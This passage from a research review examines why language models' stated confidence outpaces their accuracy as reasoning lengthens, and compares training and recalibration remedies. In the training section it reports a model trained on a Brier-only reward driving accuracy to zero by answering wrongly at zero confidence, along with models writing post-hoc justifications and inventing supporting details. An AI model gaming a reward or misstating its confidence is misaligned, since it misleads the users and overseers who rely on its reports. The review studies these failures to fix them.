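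It doesn't even follow that longer reasoning raises confidence. The argument's example of consistency is the share of tokens that support the guess. If 80% of the tokens support it throughout, that share is the same after a hundred tokens as after ten thousand. Confidence would keep growing with length only if it depended on the amount of supporting text.

First guesses are often wrong, and reasoning often replaces them. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without any reasoning. Its most common immediate answer was right on 3.3% of the problems, but the model got 76.7% right after reasoning. The first guess did influence the reasoning, though mainly by raising doubt. Across three models and three question sets, chains of reasoning were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where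 the immediate guesses differed more from the final answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when three open models settle on their final answer. They cut each reasoning chain after every sentence, made the model answer and recorded the answer's token probability. The probability usually jumped at a single sentence instead of building up gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the question set, but in Google's Gemma 4 it came after only 13% to 23%. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often gave other answers with considerable confidence and then dropped them. After it, the model often kept questioning and rechecking its answer, but the answer's probability hardly changed. These results cover only questions that the models got wrong without reasoning, and only chains that raised confidence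 in the answer by at least 50 points.

Models seldom change an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) marked each point where eight reasoning models reached a candidate answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the stretches of text between one candidate and the next confirmed the existing answer, and for most models less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

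A check that finds no mistake is evidence that the answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on the share of mistakes such checks catch. Suppose a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, and its checks correct one wrong answer in ten without spoiling any right ones. Accuracy then rises by 3 points, and an answer that survives the check is right 72% of the time (0.70 / 0.97). If the checks caught half the errors, a surviving answer would be right 82% of the time (0.70 / 0.85). A model that runs the weaker check but reports the confidence justified by the stronger one is 10 points overconfident. Kang and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their data can't show whether models do this.

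Early mistakes tend to last. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first reasoning step strongly steers the final answer, and that reasoning models correct themselves less than people assume. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines questions about images that a model answered incorrectly. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average. A quarter of the way through the reasoning chain, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead. Because the study selected wrong answers, the wrong option had to take the lead at some point, but it could have done so much later.

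Early commitment alone doesn't produce drift, however. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made models answer after each tenth of a reasoning chain and counted how many answers matched the final one. In some chains, nearly all of them matched from the start. Such a model may be very overconfident, but its agreement with its final answer can hardly rise. Early commitment therefore better explains why more reasoning fails to correct overconfidence than why it adds to it.

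Gai and colleagues also found more logical flaws in these chains, 0.47 per chain against 0.17 on commonsense questions. The relative difference was smaller on graduate-level science, at 2.78 against 2.50. Another model counted the flaws, and the paper's main example suggests that this model made mistakes. The question in that example asks what someone called James might not like. The model answering it reasons that James would probably favour option D, then answers A. Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but it looks consistent, since D is something James would probably like.

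### Does a model favour its own answer?

A chain of thought contains the model's earlier guesses. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether seeing such a guess affects confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. They measured its confidence from token probabilities.

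When the second prompt contained no new information, Gemma's average confidence was almost exactly right if its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high if the answer was shown. Across all versions of the prompt, including those with advice from a supposed second model, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. This difference vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, so the answer's text alone didn't cause it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

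This is strong evidence for a process that adds confidence without adding accuracy. The effect resembles one seen in people who answered the same general-knowledge question several times, but it is far larger. It may be weaker inside a chain of thought, where a guess often comes with a "maybe" and isn't labeled as the model's answer.

Reasoning that raises a serious objection could instead lower a model's confidence too far, if the model treats its own objections like objections from outside. In the same experiment, Gemma changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when advice disagreed with it, but only 1.1 times as much when advice agreed.

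A model can also write reasons for a decision that its reasoning didn't produce. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and its written reasoning often justified the new decision. Psychologists proposed a similar explanation for why people became more confident about syllogisms when they had more time.

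### Counting one argument several times

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It then thinks of five supporting arguments, each of them 1.5 times as likely to come up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. If the arguments are independent, the odds become

$$1.5 \times 1.5^5 \approx 11.4,$$

and the model should be 92% sure. If all five restate one consideration, only the first should count. The odds are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the justified figure is 69%. A model that counts all five is 23 points too confident. If it made the consideration up, as gpt-oss-20b did with John Mylopoulos's CV, the justified figure is still 60%.

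A model needs to see its own guess only once to be biased towards it, whereas double counting should grow each time the chain restates an argument. Researchers could separate the two effects by leaving the answer in the chain and varying how often the chain repeats an argument for it. Most of the existing evidence comes from reports that researchers gave to models, not from arguments the models produced themselves.

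In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models a question with two possible answers and six reports on it, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt included how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. When a source's three reports were certain to agree, together they were worth only one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9. Starting from an even chance, that weight would raise confidence to about 86%, when only 65% was justified.

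Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never double counted. When three agreeing reports were worth 1.27 independent ones, both models weighted them within 0.01 of that value. Both reasoned at low effort before answering, while Haiku had its thinking switched off. They are also stronger models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning prevented double counting. But it does show that reasoning doesn't always cause it, at least when the prompt spells out how the evidence is related.

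A chain of thought rarely repeats itself word for word, and a reworded argument may be harder to recognise as a repeat. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models made-up news reports containing false claims about people who don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three identical reports from different outlets, and 100% after three differently worded ones. Differently worded reports could be independent, so this increase isn't necessarily a mistake. But phi4, a smaller model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 99% after three differently worded ones, even when told in a note that the three were rewrites of one story. Gemini accepted 36% with the same note.

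Other results are mixed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested strongly discounted exact repetitions. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models could identify when several medical papers came from one trial but still gave them too much weight as evidence.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) is the closest test of how a model's own arguments affect its confidence. In one condition, a model debated a copy of itself and estimated its chance of winning in each of three rounds. The two sides' chances must average 50%, yet mean confidence rose from 64% in the first round to 75% in the last, so overconfidence grew by 11 points. When the prompt stated that each side's chance was exactly 50%, mean confidence still rose from 50% to 57%.

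Each debater had a side to defend, unlike a model answering a factual question. The debaters made new arguments as well as repeating old ones, so their confidence may have risen because they gave their own side too much weight, not because they counted the same arguments twice. People who grew more overconfident after explaining their choices to others may have similarly favored their own side.

### When repeated attempts agree

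If researchers measure confidence by agreement between attempts, they can find that it rises more than accuracy even when the reasoning isn't faulty. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time on 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single attempt is right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. Two attempts at the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on either kind of question.

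A model can make several attempts and give the majority answer, and repeating this procedure shows whether it gives the same answer.

| Attempts behind each answer | Accuracy | Agreement between reruns | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52% | −2 points |
| 15 | 61% | 66% | +5 points |
| 101 | 69% | 96% | +27 points |
| Very many | 70% | 100% | +30 points |

A majority vote over many attempts removes the effect of luck, but the model leans towards the wrong answer on 30% of the questions, and the vote settles on that answer. Going from one attempt to very many raises accuracy by 16 points and agreement by 48, a drift of +32 points.

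With very many attempts, however, the winning answer gets 60% of the votes on every question and is right on 70% of the questions. If the vote share is used as the confidence, the model looks underconfident by 10 points. Researchers who measure agreement therefore need to say whether they compare single attempts or whole votes.

A single long chain could have a similar effect if the model tries several routes and keeps the most common answer. Separate runs would then agree more, and any error that most routes share would remain. The routes do seem to overlap. Scalena and colleagues compared separate chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for the same mathematics problem and found a median overlap of 71% between the sets of intermediate guesses. Training can also raise agreement. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes research in which reinforcement learning reduced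 the variety of a model's answers.

MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* warns that repeated sampling measures a model's confidence in itself, and that even an impressive model can be confidently wrong. But greater agreement between runs can't explain a rise in stated confidence, because a model that answers once has no access to the answers it would give in other runs. If agreement on wrong answers rises with the reasoning budget while stated confidence stays flat, greater agreement is the most likely explanation for confidence rising more than accuracy.

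### Does smooth reasoning sound true?

People sometimes judge a claim more likely to be true because it is easy to read or recall. A model might similarly report more confidence after writing a fluent chain of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill became more confident when they removed the hedging phrases from its reasoning chains, which gives this idea some support. The model's confidence therefore depends partly on wording. But the experiment doesn't quite isolate fluency, because "maybe 2005" and "2005" are different claims, and a reader would be right to treat them differently. A better test would make the chain smoother or clumsier without changing any claim or its degree of doubt.

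Length alone seems to matter much less. In the secret-city game, filler raised Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence much less than a real hint did. Long chains from reasoning models also aren't especially fluent, because they are full of interruptions such as "wait". If fluency were the main cue, these models should become less confident as they write more, and a model that writes one uninterrupted argument should become more confident.

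A model's confidence may depend most on how its chain of thought ends. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model's accuracy rose step by step as it wrote its own chain. But when it was given a finished chain, it mostly took the answer stated in the text instead of retracing the steps. If a model judges its confidence in the same way, a closing remark like gpt-oss-20b's "fairly sure it's 2005" would outweigh the doubts before it.

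Wording also appears to affect stated confidence more than it affects token probabilities. Removing hedges changed R1-Distill's stated confidence, but the hedges gpt-oss-20b generated after settling on an answer barely changed that answer's probability. These results come from different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Considering other answers

Reasoning can also lower confidence that was too high. Suppose a model has vague memories that favour 1961 as the answer, with a weight of 6, and has considered only one other year, with a weight of 2. Its confidence in 1961 is 6/8, or 75%. If it then thinks of two more years, each with a weight of 2, its confidence falls to 6/12, or 50%. It still answers 1961, so its accuracy is the same, but its confidence now accounts for years it had overlooked. This would explain why R1-Distill became much more confident when Yoon and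 colleagues deleted the alternatives from its reasoning chains.

At least some of these second thoughts reflect real changes in belief. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) estimated two large reasoning models' beliefs from their internal activations, and found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where those beliefs shifted a great deal. This is consistent with Scalena and colleagues' finding that later rechecking has little effect, since a response can contain a real change of mind followed by several checks that change little.

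A model that can recognize a fault in an answer may still adopt that answer. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge whether proposed answers to logic problems were valid. In separate trials, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. Those answers were supplied to the models, but a model could also ignore a fault it finds in its own answer.

Extra reasoning could raise or lower confidence, and which it does should depend partly on whether the model has already settled on an answer. New text is more likely to introduce another answer before that point, and mostly confirms the existing one afterwards, which makes double counting and bias towards the model's own answer more likely. Gemma 4 settles much earlier in its chains than gpt-oss-20b, so the same increase in reasoning budget could affect the two models differently.

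Question difficulty also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Boppana and colleagues found that models settled on an answer early on easy recall questions and reasoned more genuinely on hard science questions. Gai and colleagues found the opposite in small models they trained on arithmetic puzzles, which committed early more often when the puzzles were harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models still got easy questions right after researchers corrupted their reasoning, but on hard questions they followed the written reasoning even when it was wrong. The written reasoning should therefore affect answers most on hard questions, whether it is right or wrong.

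On a hard mathematics problem, a wrong answer can lead to a contradiction that makes the model reconsider. A model trying to recall an obscure date has no such check. It can list other years, which should make it less confident, but it can't rule any of them out by reasoning. If it keeps writing, it may start to produce support for one of them, as Zhao and colleagues saw when gpt-oss-20b invented details that built on one another. Confidence should rise faster than accuracy most easily on questions like these, once the model has run out of alternatives and still has reasoning budget left.

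## What in training causes the drift, and what reduces it?

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05 if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it does best to guess every time. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it scores the same whether it always reports 99% or reports its actual chance of being right.

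### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by subtracting each answer's Brier score from its reward, a method they call RLCR. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
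|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which is highest when $q = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

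The Brier penalty doesn't work as the only training signal. A model that is 60% likely to be right and says so receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence receives none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was perfect. A logarithmic penalty carries a similar risk, even when right answers earn a point. A model that is 30% likely to be right and says so then scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence scores zero. In a toy guessing game, a model trained that way made an invalid guess nearly every time, though this didn't happen on ordinary factual questions.

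Under RLCR, the expected reward for answering, $p^2$, is never negative, so the model should always answer and let the user decide which answers to ignore. Developers who want the model to decline can reward it for saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, then asked it for its confidence on every question. Its ECE was 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR, probably because the reward had taught it only whether an answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

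### Calibration before and after training

In practice, stated confidence rises during training even when the reward ignores it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, to solve mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. A version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on competition problems. If the model was overconfident throughout, its accuracy rose only about half as much as its confidence.

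Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself causes the drift. They claim to prove that every policy that earns the maximum reward puts all its probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct responses earns just as much. Training may still concentrate the probability on one response, because each success makes the same response more likely next time.

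Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
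|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers improved calibration on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that mean confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. On the other sets, confidence rose by about as much but accuracy hardly changed, so the gap between them widened by about 6 points. The model was as certain on these sets as it had learned to be on HotpotQA.

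These experiments compare models before and after training. They help explain why reasoning models start out so confident, and why training hasn't removed any drift that a longer chain produces. But they don't vary the thinking budget, so they don't show that the reward makes confidence rise with the length of the chain. The RLCR model wrote only about 250 tokens per HotpotQA question, so its good calibration there may not carry over to chains of tens of thousands of tokens.

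### Does honesty cost accuracy?

RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss on competition mathematics, and they give a theoretical reason to expect one. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by writing its most confident responses less often, but those responses are the most likely to be right. A training step that improves calibration therefore works against accuracy. This is compatible with the proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration, because the proof describes the best possible model and not the training steps towards it.

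Their remedy is to reward the reasoning only for correct answers and the stated confidence only for calibration. Across five mathematics sets, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. ECE was 0.128, against 0.435 for the original model. Damani and colleagues had tested a similar separation. Accuracy held up, but AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They had started from a model already trained on correctness alone, which may have made it too overconfident for the later training to correct.

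Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, compared several rewards on two small models. In their own method, C3RL, the model states its confidence from 1 to 10. It earns a point for a right answer, plus a bonus if it stated more than 5 and was right, or 5 or less and was wrong. In the opposite cases it pays a penalty. A further term rewards it for solving questions that the original model always failed, and penalises it for failing those the original always solved. These are averages over three sets of text questions:

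| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B ECE | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 54.9% | 0.337 | 43.9% | 0.276 |
| Right answers only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.380 |
| Brier penalty only | 56.6% | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.081 |
| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 46.7% | 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.159 |

When Llama was trained with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell by almost half. The theory predicts this drop because a model can earn a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. C3RL gave Qwen the best balance of accuracy and calibration. For Llama, it was more accurate than RLCR but less well calibrated.

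Yang and colleagues attribute C3RL's advantage partly to finer-grained confidence, since RLCR in their tests drifted towards stating either 1 or 10. Judging by the rewards, though, RLCR should be the finer-grained of the two. C3RL's bonus is the same for a 6 as for a 10, so the model has no incentive to tell them apart, whereas RLCR's Brier penalty gives it a reason to state the exact number. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the RLCR model used the whole scale, and often stated confidence between 40% and 80%.

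The difference may lie in which confidence levels a model tends to state before this training begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states. If it says "30%" once in a thousand attempts, training can almost never reward that number, even when it would have been better. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

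They therefore first teach the model to use low confidence numbers. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the attempts succeed, the target is 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which still averages 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target, but imitates the reasoning only from right answers. Across 16 question sets, this first stage improved calibration and ranking for all five reward methods they tried, including RLCR and C3RL, while accuracy stayed similar.

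*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes CREDO, a training method that computes confidence directly from the model and adjusts it by ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't train on stated confidence because a number sampled as text adds randomness to the training signal. CREDO also gives more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared, in both mathematics and programming.

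### Asking for a second opinion

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it to check its work. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The fresh session couldn't change the answer. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to look for flaws in the reasoning, and a prompt to look for flaws with the original confidence hidden.

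The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE across three difficult question sets. Asking for flaws usually lowered it, especially on obscure facts. In the Jasper Johns example, confidence fell from 75% to 20% after the review found that the date rested on "inexact biographical guesses". People also became better calibrated when they had to write down a reason against their answer.

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved with the critical prompts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The share of its answers with a confidence of 90% to 95% nearly doubled after review. On one chemistry question, Claude chose the wrong option with 90% confidence, and all three reviews endorsed the argument and raised the figure to 95%. Since the answers stayed the same, lower accuracy can't explain the result. The prompts attributed the reasoning to "the first model", which should have reduced any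 bias towards the model's own answer, so Claude may simply have found the argument convincing.

o3-mini also got the chemistry question wrong. Its confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral review and fell to 75% when the prompt asked for flaws. But the review never found the error. It complained that the argument lacked detail, and still called the conclusion plausible. A request for flaws may lower confidence in right answers for the same reason, and on the easier yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the harshest prompt did slightly worsen ECE. To show that reviewers can recognise mistakes, researchers would need to compare how far confidence falls on right and on wrong answers.

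### Knowing when to stop

If confidence rises faster than accuracy only late in a chain of reasoning, stopping earlier should help. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect when its reasoning no longer adds anything new, and ended the chain there. The model maintained its performance with as much as 60% fewer thinking tokens on questions like those used in training, and 20% fewer on other kinds. The "calibration" in the title refers to the decision to stop, so these results don't show whether stopping early brings the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy.

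Calibrated test-time scaling, or *CaTS*, limits the number of attempts a model makes rather than the length of each one. It first trains the model to predict how well its own attempts would agree, so that the model can estimate its confidence from a single attempt. It then stops sampling once the confidence in an answer is high enough. With at most 16 attempts, this raised accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 73.7% to 83.6%. However, because the training target is agreement, the method also teaches the model to be confident when its attempts agree on a wrong answer.

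Hiremath and Hiremath propose CABStop, the only one of these rules that directly targets the drift. At regular intervals, the model gives a provisional answer and a confidence, then generates several continuations from that point. The share of continuations that reach the same answer is used to estimate accuracy. If confidence exceeds this estimate by more than a set margin, such as 10 points, the rule stops the chain.

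Suppose that after 512 tokens a model is 75% confident and four of five continuations agree, giving an estimate of 80%. The reasoning continues. After 1,024 tokens, four of five still agree, but confidence has reached 92%. The rule then stops the reasoning and returns the answer with 92% confidence, even though it has just classed that figure as inflated. Returning 80% instead would be an easy improvement.

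If all five continuations make the same mistake, the estimate is 100% and the rule never intervenes. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this failure, which is serious because overconfidence does the most harm when mistakes are shared. The rule can also stop too soon, since a model with high confidence and disagreeing continuations may need more reasoning. In their experiment, Llama's confidence gap was above 24 points at every budget, so with an accurate estimate the rule would typically have stopped at the first check.

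Hiremath and Hiremath haven't tested CABStop. They argue that it is optimal by assuming that confidence never falls and that accuracy has stopped improving, so they assume the drift that CABStop is meant to detect.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's stated confidence without retraining the model. They run it on held-out questions with known answers and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the system reports 70% when the model later states 90%.

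Hobor and colleagues recalibrated the models' 95% ranges for population statistics, which had been far too narrow. On questions with known answers, they measured how large the errors were relative to the ranges, then widened new ranges to match. The widened ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, effort level and dataset, so most of the overconfidence was consistent enough to correct.

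A correction fitted at one thinking budget can fail at another. In *ThinkJev*, the token probabilities of Qwen3.5-27B needed a much higher temperature after a full chain than without thinking. In a simplified case with two options, using the no-thinking temperature after a full chain would give about 98% confidence to answers that are right 83% of the time. More thinking can also reduce the correction needed. In the forecasting tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value more often at high effort, so a correction fitted at low effort would make them wider than necessary. GPT-5.1's coverage hardly changed, so one correction might work at all its effort levels. Developers have to measure calibration at each budget to know which case applies. The shortfall in coverage also grew when the researchers asked for a higher confidence level, so the correction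 has to suit that level as well.

Hiremath and Hiremath recommend tracking the confidence gap on held-out questions separately for each budget, which is good advice whether or not one accepts their results. The questions also need to resemble the ones users will ask, because calibration can differ between datasets. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether their conventionally trained model was right, and its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the six other datasets.

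Lowering every number by a fixed rule leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't improve AUROC.

### What the remedies cost

Training for calibration can reduce accuracy somewhat, and the amount depends on the method. In one version of RLCR, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Much of the loss occurred because the model, after training on mathematics, would work out the right answer to another kind of question and then write an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

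Reasoning about uncertainty also takes tokens. The RLCR model used 249 per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. When the RLCR model skipped the uncertainty analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the other model's 0.37. Most of the calibration benefit therefore takes only 21 extra tokens per question after training. Wang and colleagues add a first training stage that requires 50 attempts per question, but it runs only once.

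A second-pass review requires another run for every answer, with the first chain in the prompt. CABStop could require up to 40 extra runs per answer if it checked a 4,096-token chain every 512 tokens, with five continuations each time. Good confidence estimates can reduce computation. Yang and colleagues used theirs to stop sampling once one answer had a clear lead in total confidence. This matched the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote with about 11 attempts on familiar questions and 5 on other text questions.

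Recalibration needs little computation per answer but many labelled questions. If the difference between confidence and outcome has a standard deviation of 0.45, measuring its average to within 3 points takes about 860 questions. A model with five effort levels would need about 4,300 runs, and developers would have to repeat them for each new model.

Calibrated confidence can also leave users with fewer answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but gives every answer 95% confidence, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong one loses three. A user who trusts the model accepts every answer and loses 20 points per 100 questions. After recalibration, every answer has 70% confidence, below the 75% needed to break even. The user rejects them all, which avoids the loss but also gives up 70 right answers. Recovering some of them would require confidence scores that better separate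 right answers from wrong ones.
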